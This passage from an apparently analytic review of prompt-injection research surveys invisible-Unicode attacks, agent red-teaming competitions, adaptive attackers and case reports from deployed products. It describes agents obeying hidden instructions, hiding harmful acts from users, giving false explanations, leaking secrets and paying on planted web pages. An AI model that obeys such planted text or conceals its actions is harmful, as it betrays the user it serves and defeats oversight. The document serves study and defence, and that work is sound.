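Graves found that the aggressive wording lowered obedience from 32.0% to 23.9% in Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Sonnet. The comparison isn't fair, because the aggressive requests always came with full reading instructions and the harmless ones often didn't. The published averages add up only if the harmless group includes the trials without hints. Sonnet's increase may therefore come from the extra instructions.

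For GPT-5.2, the same flaw obscures the size of the drop. Almost all its successes involved zero-width characters and the code tool, so the overall rate of 6.1% corresponds to roughly 24% under those conditions, compared with about 70% for harmless requests with the same help. The model had the same means of decoding both kinds of request, so it probably identified the aggressive ones as attacks after decoding them.

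### Weak points in the design

All the hidden requests asked for a single harmless word. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can read and follow a hidden instruction, but a model that answers a trivia question with the wrong word on request might still refuse to send invoices to a stranger. Graves also didn't test the same requests in visible text, so we don't know how many of them the models would have followed anyway.

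The grading is rough. On the control questions, which had no hidden text, the program marked only 62 to 90% of responses correct, depending on the model and setting. Haiku's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had the code tool. Graves attributes this to long responses that the word-matching program failed to recognise as correct, which seems plausible because the questions were easy trivia. If so, the program probably missed some obedient responses too. It could also count a model as having obeyed when the model quoted the hidden word in a warning and then gave no answer. Graves does not report checking any grades by hand.

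These errors are too small to explain a jump from 0.8% to 49.2%. They matter more for the unhinted rates, where a few wrong grades could double or halve the result. The test covered only two companies' models, so the results may not carry over to other companies' models.

### Noticing hidden text without being able to read it

*Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) distinguishes between noticing hidden text and reading it. Hellmeier hid a two-word message in a dummy text by ten methods and showed the resulting texts to six models that could not run code. The methods used zero-width characters, unusual spaces or lookalike letters.

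GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly said whether each of the eleven texts (ten altered, plus the original) contained a message. Claude Sonnet 4 got one wrong. But when Hellmeier named the method and asked for the message, no model recovered it in full from any of the ten altered texts. Only providing the method's source code made a real difference. With it, GPT-5 recovered the message from five texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from four, or five if capitalization is ignored. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered none.

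Hellmeier ran each case once and included only one unaltered text, which is far too few to measure false alarms. Some of the partial successes may also be guesses. Sonnet answered "Hello" or "Hello World" in seven cases where the message was completely different, so its two answers of "Secret", which happened to match half the message, are weak evidence that it read the message.

A model that notices hidden characters may not warn the user about them. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only software extracting the PDF's text would find. Both assistants noticed that the document was odd and solved the sixth problem anyway. This was one harmless quiz, and it doesn't show how either assistant would handle invisible Unicode characters.

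### Newer models that obeyed without a hint

A test from August 2026 seems to contradict Graves's low unhinted rates. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) tests a way for teachers to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. The researchers used tag characters to hide an instruction in the assignment, telling the model to open with a reminder about academic honesty and close with a fixed phrase that the teacher could search for.

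Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each added the phrase in all six trials, with no hint and no mention of a code tool. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, probably because OpenAI's product had removed the characters. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden instruction and told the user about it instead of following it. This would be the best of the three outcomes for Maria, though it ruins the trap for a teacher.

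Six successes in six trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and the trials used only two assignments. But even 61% is far above 1.1%. Graves tested no Grok or Gemini models, so the two studies may have tested models that behave differently.

That can't be the whole explanation if an earlier comparison by Aiersilan and colleagues is right. They rated Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 together as obeying in every trial, whereas Graves found that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never obeyed without a hint. But Aiersilan and colleagues based their ratings on both their own trials and other people's reports, and it isn't clear how much of the Claude rating comes from each.

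The hidden requests also differed. Graves's was very short, interrupted the question after its first word, and contradicted what the user had asked. The classroom instruction was longer, came after the assignment by default, and called for an addition that a model could make while still doing the assignment. A model may well be more likely to add a line than to give a wrong answer.

Compatibility with the visible task doesn't fully explain the classroom results. When the researchers added a visible instruction that forbade opening remarks and closing lines, Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped adding the phrase, but Grok 4.5 followed the invisible instruction instead in five of six trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all six. Telling the models to ignore any instructions inside the pasted text, or to treat that text as data, worked much better, with the phrase appearing in only 4 of 51 trials across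 three such wordings. However, the invisible instruction was harmless, and nobody revised it to get around the warning.

Older results vary just as widely. In January 2025, the security company Trend Micro tested seven models with tag characters and reported that the rate of obedience ranged from 3% for Mixtral 8x7B to 87.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later version of that Claude model obeyed 56% of the time. Trend Micro published the figures to advertise a product that blocked every attack in the test, and all seven models are now obsolete.

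Products from the same company can also differ, or change within days. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, obeyed invisible text in a file of instructions. On a retest about a week later, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused, but the claude.ai website lacked this protection.

The same filter miss rate can thus lead to quite different outcomes. Suppose a filter misses 100% of instructions written in tag characters. If the model behaves like those in Graves's unhinted trials without code tools, about 1% of the attacks or fewer would succeed. If it behaves like Gemini 3.1 Pro in the classroom test, most harmless requests would succeed. If the application deletes the characters before the model reads them, none would succeed.

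There seem to be no published tests of this kind on GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 are the closest available.

### Characters hidden in an emoji

There also seems to be no controlled test of instructions hidden in variation selectors attached to an emoji, only informal trials. Butler (2025), in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*, noted that tokenisers generally preserve these characters but that models did not seem willing to decode them on their own. Some managed it when they could run code, which matches Graves's results. Solving such a puzzle shows only that a model can decode the text.

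In January 2026, FireTail tried the technique on six chatbots. Gemini detected unusual characters in an emoji but could not read the hidden word. When the visible part of the message explained how to decode the characters, Gemini carried out a hidden command to print a phrase. Grok did so on a second attempt. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's chatbot did not. FireTail, which sells a product that detects such messages, does not report success rates or describe a control.

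This is also a weak disguise because Maria would see a stranger's instructions for decoding the emoji that hides the command.

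## Competitions and adaptive tests against whole agents

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that researchers had written in advance, and many tested only a filter or only a model. A stranger who wanted Maria's invoices would watch what happened and rewrite the email. Public competitions come closer to this, because hundreds of people attack the same agents for prize money and can revise failed attempts as often as they like.

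### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. Four scenarios served as a pilot, so the results cover the other 37.

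In one scenario, which closely resembles Maria's morning routine, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. One of the messages looks like marketing but contains the attacker's text, which is meant to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers had written the conversation up to the point where the agent reads the planted text. Participants supplied only that text, and the agent then had one turn to act, which could include several tool calls.

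To win, a participant usually had to make the agent do the harmful act and give the user no sign of it in its answer. Users seldom look beyond the final answer, so if the attack is concealed, they have no reason to undo the damage.

A program checked the act by comparing the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the target. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 for each. A response failed on concealment if the agent did the harmful act but asked for confirmation or mentioned a suspicious instruction. Some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation. The scoring model did not see the attacker's text, which made the model harder to manipulate. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both tests, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the model. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with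 earlier competitions and did not tune it on these data.

The headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful acts because an attempt must also pass the concealment test to count. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the target act in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge of the visible response, for a headline rate of 8.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the share that passed was 23.7% and the headline rate was 0.5%, which implies that it carried out the harmful act in about 2% of attempts. Acts that fail the concealment test still do harm, since a stranger has Maria's invoices even if the assistant tells her it sent them.

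### Successes out of what?

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and change the text before asking for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues count every try as an attempt and every request for a verdict as a submission. After they removed exact repeats against the same model in the same scenario, 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes remained. The success rate is therefore either

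$$\frac{8{,}648}{271{,}588} \approx 3.2\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{8{,}648}{67{,}634} \approx 12.8\%.$$

Participants had already seen the response when they submitted, so the rate per submission depends heavily on how well they could recognise a win. Someone who submitted only certain wins would score close to 100% against any model. Dziemian and colleagues compare models using the rate per attempt, which has the opposite weakness because every half-formed idea counts as a failure.

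A company might care more about whether any attack succeeded than about the success rate. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts succeeded, covering all 37 scenarios. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable by number of scenarios. The number of scenarios matters more if attackers can share a text that works. That number also depends on attackers' effort. Successes against every model kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so in a longer competition attackers would probably have beaten Opus 4.5 in more of the remaining 24 scenarios.

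Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a computer (16.2%, against 8.9% for tool use), as was Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). The computer average covers fewer models because three could not process images. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding rate was lower because those scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, invented scenarios may make agents look somewhat more vulnerable than they are.

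In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro found that the most capable GPT-3 model was the easiest to hijack. In the Arena, models that scored higher on a difficult science exam were instead slightly harder to attack, but with 13 models that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

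### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether an attack on one model works on another. They collected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine per combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. They left out the computer scenarios for models that could not process images.

The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded in 44 to 81% of trials against each of the other models. With so few attacks, any one of these percentages could be off by about 15 points, but even the lowest is high. A company's model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed against a competitor's more robust one. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Of the 276 that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, almost none worked on Opus 4.5.

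Across the whole collection, the success rate was 2.5% against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL. It was 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. These rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. The collection took 344 attacks from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5, because participants had beaten Gemini more often. The Opus 4.5 rate also includes repeats of those 44 attacks. If half of them worked again, roughly the share Dziemian and colleagues report for the more robust models, they account for about a third of its 67 or so failures.

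Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when run against it again, so a single trial can be misleading. The organisers ran each attack only once per model because of the cost, and they acknowledge that this makes individual results unreliable.

A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

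### Disguised text in the Arena

Disguising text seems to have made little difference in the competition. The researchers used language models to label the strategies in each attempt, about four per attempt on average. One label covered encoded or hidden text, including invisible characters and words that a web page's styling hides. About 24,800 attempts had this label, and 3.4% of them succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

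But the disguises had almost nothing to get past, because the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters and no user was looking at the planted text. The 3.4% suggests that the models could often cope with the disguises participants chose, at least when those were combined with other strategies. It doesn't measure how the same texts would do against a product with a working filter.

### How far the Arena's rates carry over

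Participants knew much more than Maria's stranger would. They saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly what the agent had to do, including the tool call and its details. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents that act in a single turn.

That seems too generous. The attackers had unusually good information, but the rates average over skilled and unskilled attempts, and a selected set of strong attacks can succeed much more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, about nine times the success rate against the model in the Arena.

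Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of the activity, and everyone could switch between models and scenarios. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. So the broad ranking is probably sound, but small differences between models may reflect who happened to attack them.

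Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking turned off, so they did not write out their reasoning before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. In the transfer test, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it, a modest difference in one model. Gemini's result shows that thinking alone does not make an agent safe.

Developers of the tested models also took part in the project. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon helped develop scenarios, and employees of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are among the co-authors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had some of the lowest rates. Participants saw only random code names for the models, which rules out the simplest kind of favouritism, and Amazon's Nova models did poorly even though Amazon had helped. But a company that knows what kinds of scenario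 are coming can prepare for them, and other developers may not have had that chance.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who learn

A fixed set of attacks makes models easier to compare because each is tested on the same texts. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, uses 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, with 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. More capable models were not necessarily more robust, and models seldom refused an injected instruction openly. Filters designed for chat also did poorly on instructions in the agent's environment, much as Biswas found with documents.

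A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, since real attackers keep trying new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences could get past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured what an attacker gains by learning. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro play both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, which gave the defender tasks such as sorting support tickets, approving expenses or assessing a supplier. Each of the 945 battles lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could see its earlier texts, the defender's responses and the scores, while the defender started afresh every round.

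| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with one round would have found almost nothing. But repetition alone can raise a success rate, so Jain and colleagues ran a control in three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while those that could not won none of 36 with the same limit of 15 attempts. Even allowing for chance, the true success rate without that history is unlikely to be above 10%. At least in those scenarios, most of the gain came from learning from earlier attempts.

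Memory also helped the defender. In another control, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the defender forgot earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it remembered them. An assistant that reads Maria's mail each morning without remembering earlier emails would have no reason to find the stranger's tenth email more suspicious than the first.

Jain and colleagues then made something like a fixed test set by recording the texts from 62 successful battles and replaying them unchanged. The recordings succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% on the other two. As in the Arena, attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Recordings from battles against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those from battles against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A company that tested its agent on recordings made against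 a weaker model could easily overestimate the agent's safety.

The rates depend on some debatable scoring. One scenario, about support tickets, supplied 30 of the 108 successes. The attacker won in that scenario if the defender repeated a certain referral code in any draft reply, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket. Without this scenario, the rates within 15 rounds would be 5.7% for both Opus and GPT-5.4 and 14.7% for Gemini. The models also had no tools to act with and only wrote structured answers.

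Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that were hidden by averaging over scenarios. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, Opus as defender gave away a previous user's password or a similar secret in 38 of 60 battles, compared with 12 of 60 for Gemini. When the attacker falsely claimed authority to get a scientific paper accepted, Gemini gave in in 47 of 60 battles and Opus in none. The better choice for a company therefore depends on which of these failures is more likely in its application.

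Because so many things affect a rate, it helps to change only one at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method that does this with an adaptive attacker, based on a study of 14 models.

### What 1,433 winning attacks had in common

Jain and colleagues also organised a competition on the AgentBeats platform in March and April 2026. Teams wrote attacking or defending programs, all using the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 valid battles, or about 20%, on 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Their success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs. Because the model was always the same, this variation came from the instructions and software around it.

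Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a blog post by the same researchers, sorts 1,433 of the winning attacks into ten groups by their style of persuasion. Four of the groups contained 664 of the attacks (46%). Each of these four had won in several unrelated scenarios, and together they covered 14 of the 21. For example, false claims that someone had already given approval worked on both an expense reviewer and an agent that reorders industrial supplies. The attacks in each of the other six groups came mostly from one scenario.

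Lambda concludes that a red team should count the kinds of persuasion it has tried as well as the kinds of application. This is sensible, and the Arena's group of 63 attacks supports it. The 46% figure is less reliable. Each team ran its attacking program in all 21 scenarios, so the shared styles may partly reflect the habits of a few successful teams. The 1,433 attacks are also fewer than half of the wins that Jain and colleagues later counted, and a different selection might have produced different groups.

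When the competition switched from public scenarios to unseen ones, a team that had built specialised attacks for each type of public scenario fell at least 13 places, and a team that had used general methods rose at least 13. Two teams are not much evidence, but the result is what one would expect if attackers, like filters, can overfit to a known test set.

About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Lambda attributes the different outcomes to that word. Chance may explain many of them, because even unchanged texts succeeded in only about two-thirds of the replays. Telling the two explanations apart would require running both versions many times. Either way, the failure of one wording is weak evidence that another will fail.

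### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. These results are hard to compare across companies, and even a single model can have very different rates. The table combines the rates already given for Opus 4.5 with Gray Swan's repeated-attempt figures and Anthropic's published results for its browser extension.

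| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Arena, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Arena, attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

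Both the 63% and the 1.4% come from tests that allowed 100 attempts. Gray Swan's figure is the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts works. In the browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but Anthropic calculated the rate as a share of all attacks the model encountered. An attacker could therefore get through in many environments while the published rate stayed low.

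Attack success rates also vary with what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gives a rate of 0% after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer with thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

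Anthropic's later models have much lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be up to about 2% of such scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports a rate of 0.2% for a single attempt. It describes the test as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes.

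That is a large improvement, though part of it may be specific to the test. The Arena's organisers gave each partner company the attacks on its own models, and training on those attacks may improve resistance to similar attacks more than to new ones. TechFeed notes that Claude models had come close to a perfect result on an older test, so this one replaced it.

Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November and again covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

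OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Typed instructions therefore succeeded 0.01% of the time and planted ones 2.87%, hundreds of times as often. The 2.87% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 0.2%, because the attacks were different and may not have been equally strong.

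The closest thing to a comparable result for Google's Gemini 4 seems to come from PromptArmor, an outside security vendor with a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that Gemini 4 resists most existing test sets, a marked change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also shows that the model is not immune.

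Meta's published figures are for guardrails rather than a model. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's tools together reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. CAISI's tests on AgentDojo showed that newly written attacks can succeed far more often than known ones, so an attacker who adapts to Meta's tools may succeed more than 1.75% of the time.

Even when the same outside company tests every model, the results may not be fully comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, planted instructions in 85 recorded agent sessions. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Shade may be unusually good at finding Claude's weaknesses, which would make other models look safer than they are. But Anthropic has also used Shade in its own evaluations,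 so newer Claude models may have become unusually good at resisting it.

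## Case reports from deployed products and sightings on the web

Researchers set up nearly all the agents in the tests and competitions above in order to attack them. A product in daily use also has filters, staff who read its output and years of ordinary web code around the model, any of which may stop an attack or make it worse. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from security researchers, who publish accounts of failures they caused in real products, and from other teams that search the public web for instructions already planted there.

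### An inflated bug report

HackerOne runs a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies for a reward, or bounty, that grows with the flaw's severity. In early 2024 it was trying out an assistant called Hai, which could read a report, explain it to staff and suggest a severity. Because outsiders write the reports, Hai routinely read untrusted text.

That February, the security researchers Hazem Elsayad and Joseph Thacker submitted a mock report. Its visible text described a common website flaw that would typically be rated medium, according to Matthews (2024) in *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne's GenAI*. The report also contained a message in tag characters, which staff could not see. When someone asked Hai for a severity, it rated the flaw critical and recommended a top reward. Matthews, who works for Elsayad's employer Cyrex, says Hai also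 demanded better treatment for Elsayad and, if the argument went on long enough, suggested legal action against its creator.

A recommendation from Hai is not itself a payment. According to HackerOne's current documentation, Hai changes nothing without approval and shows a suggested severity change as a button for the user to press. If this was also true in 2024, the attacker still had to mislead a person, though through a tool that person had some reason to trust. Neither account mentions a real report that won an inflated bounty this way.

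Croft, in *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*, reports two repairs. HackerOne began removing tag characters before passing text to Hai, and it added an instruction telling Hai to ignore characters that people cannot see. A retest confirmed the repair, and the two researchers shared a bounty of $2,500. Matthews mentions only the new instructions and presents the removal of special characters as Cyrex's own advice. Perhaps HackerOne adopted that advice later. The difference matters because an instruction leaves the hidden message in the prompt and relies on the model to disregard it. (Cyrex suggested removing everything outside the basic English character set, which would also ruin text in most other languages.)

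Croft doesn't describe the retest, so it may have covered only the original message. Even so, few published cases report a retest at all.

Croft wrote the article to announce Gray Swan's contest on invisible text. The article overstates the results of Butler's emoji experiment by treating them as confirmation that models can read a message hidden in variation selectors.

### A calendar invitation with two versions

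Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's email and calendar. In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at FireTail, sent a calendar invitation that contained tag characters. The recipient saw an ordinary event, but Gemini gave details that were not on the screen. Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, says in his summary, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, that the hidden text could replace the meeting's description, its link, and the organiser's name and address. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation first.

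Most of this is document poisoning, because naming a false organiser plants false information rather than an instruction. The hidden text did also include an instruction to leave out one address. Gemini didn't send or delete anything, so any harm would come later, if the user believed the details or followed the link.

FireTail reported the ASCII smuggling attack on Gemini to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" response, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* relays FireTail's account that Google considered the attack one that "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and thought a change would not make users less prone to it. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) took this to mean that Google planned no fix.

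Google's argument is only partly right. Anyone can put a false name in a visible invitation, and the recipient has to fall for it either way. But the recipient can at least inspect a visible name, and here the falsehood comes from the user's own assistant. The argument also fails for agents that act, because an attacker doesn't need to deceive a person. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes the same weakness in Google's coding agent Jules, which reads the task descriptions that people post beside a software project. Invisible text in one of these could lead Jules to add a backdoor to the code or run commands. By that account, Google had known of the weakness for over a year and had not fixed it in the model or in the interface that developers use, so every application built on Gemini inherited it. In the classroom test of August 2026, two newer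 Gemini models followed invisible instructions every time, which suggests that Google's position had not changed much.

Gavish (April 2026) wrote for Google's security team that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" (*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). That is fair for injection in general, but tag characters are an unusually easy part of the problem because a short program can recognise them.

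Other companies have made that fix in their own applications. Invisible text could make Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, find a secret on the developer's machine and send it out. Embrace The Red reports that Sourcegraph has fixed this. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that the risk in that coding tool depended on which model the user chose. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed able to detect the invisible characters but not to follow the instructions in them, while other models offered in the tool could follow them.

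FireTail found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the invisible characters. As with GPT-5.2 in the trivia test, an outsider can't easily tell whether the product deleted the characters or the model ignored the hidden text. Only deletion still protects users when the company changes its model.

### Ordinary flaws around the model

Many websites display text that strangers wrote. A site can encode this text first, so that the browser shows any code in it as plain characters. If it doesn't, the browser may run the code. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. Web developers were dealing with it long before chatbots, which have given it new places to occur.

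*From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) describes five findings from paid tests by the security company Securing. One client's chatbot searched the web and listed its sources under each answer. The application displayed the sources' titles and descriptions without encoding them. Nastaj put code in a profile page that the chatbot was likely to cite, and showed the client that an attacker could steal the token that kept a user logged in and take over the account.

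The model made no mistake, since it only cited a relevant page. Training it to resist injected instructions would not have helped, and a filter for instructions might have found none.

In another case, a logistics company let administrators read customers' conversations with its support chatbot in a separate application. When an administrator opened a conversation, code typed by an anonymous customer ran in the administrator's browser and could steal their session. The attack depended little on the chatbot's reply. Testers who used only the chat window would have found that customers could attack themselves, but missed the more serious risk to administrators.

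The clearest prompt injection among the five was at a bank whose staff or customers could create assistants by filling in a name, a description and instructions. Guardrails stopped an assistant from insulting the bank even when its instructions told it to. But the application copied the assistant's name into the system prompt, and an instruction in the name field worked. The developers had by mistake, in effect, given a user's words the highest priority. Nastaj advises keeping user input out of the system prompt. The test produced offensive text, which is embarrassing for a bank but much less serious than a stolen account.

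The other two findings did not involve injection. An error message exposed a service key, and a hundred demanding requests made an application unavailable for about ten minutes. Nastaj recommends a fix for each of the five findings but reports no retests.

Quarkslab, another security company, found a worse combination of flaws in a customer's live system. To protect the customer, it recreated the flaws in an invented medical assistant. It used a substitute model because the original was no longer available, so the demonstration shows how the attack works but not how reliably it worked on the original model. Quarkslab's account is undated, but the demonstration is timestamped 27 May 2026.

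The customer's chatbot would repeat code in its answer if a user asked, and the page would run that code. This flaw alone let users attack only themselves. But the application also let code on the page read the cookie that identified a logged-in user, and it would show a conversation to any logged-in user who had its address. By combining the three flaws, someone with an ordinary account could take over an administrator's account, and so the whole platform, once the administrator opened a link.

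Fixing any one of them would have stopped this particular attack chain. Quarkslab mainly recommended encoding the model's output before display, along with restricting scripts and properly checking who may read a conversation. It doesn't report a retest either.

GitHub also responded to a similar problem without changing the model. In June 2025 a researcher found that planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, leak source code and secrets from private projects. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 on a standard scale. GitHub stopped the assistant from displaying any images, which closed the route through which data had leaked. Not every company acts as firmly. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reports a data leak that still worked at publication, although xAI had known of it since June.

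### What a single case leaves out

One successful demonstration proves that a failure can occur, which may be enough to justify a repair if the harm is serious. Estimating how often the failure occurs requires knowing how many attempts were made or how many comparable products were tested. It isn't clear from the accounts of the Hai case how many wordings Elsayad and Thacker tried, or whether other companies' assistants resisted the same trick.

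Counting cases doesn't fix this. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, reports that prompt injection findings on HackerOne's platform rose 540% in a year, which makes 6.4 times as many. The number of reports is roughly

$$N = n \times p \times r,$$

where $n$ is the number of tests, $p$ the share that find a flaw and $r$ the share of those flaws that someone reports. If researchers ran eight times as many tests and applications became a fifth less likely to fail, $N$ would still be 6.4 times as large, since 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. HackerOne's figure shows that researchers are finding more of these flaws. It can't show whether the average application got worse.

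The published record probably also leaves out unsuccessful attacks, because a security company that tests many products will write about the products that failed. Most of the companies behind these cases have something to sell. Securing and Quarkslab sell tests like those they describe, and FireTail sells detection. This is no reason to disbelieve the findings, several of which the product owners confirmed by fixing the flaws. FireTail's comparison of chatbots is more useful than most cases because it includes three that passed.

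Published cases also leave out some failures. Clients may forbid publication, companies seldom announce flaws that their own staff found, and attacks that nobody notices go unreported. The published cases therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often failures occur.

### Pages written for agents

Researchers carried out the attacks in all the product cases above. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, apparently by criminals, that the security company found on the public web in 2026.

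The first campaign used a fake documentation site for a Python library, with keywords that helped it rank in searches a coding agent might make. Text hidden from human readers and metadata for search engines presented a $3 licence payment as a routine step in fixing a technical error. Zscaler linked the same operator to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell models to treat the fake site as the official one.

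The evidence so far shows only that the text was planted. To test whether agents would obey it, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money could move. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

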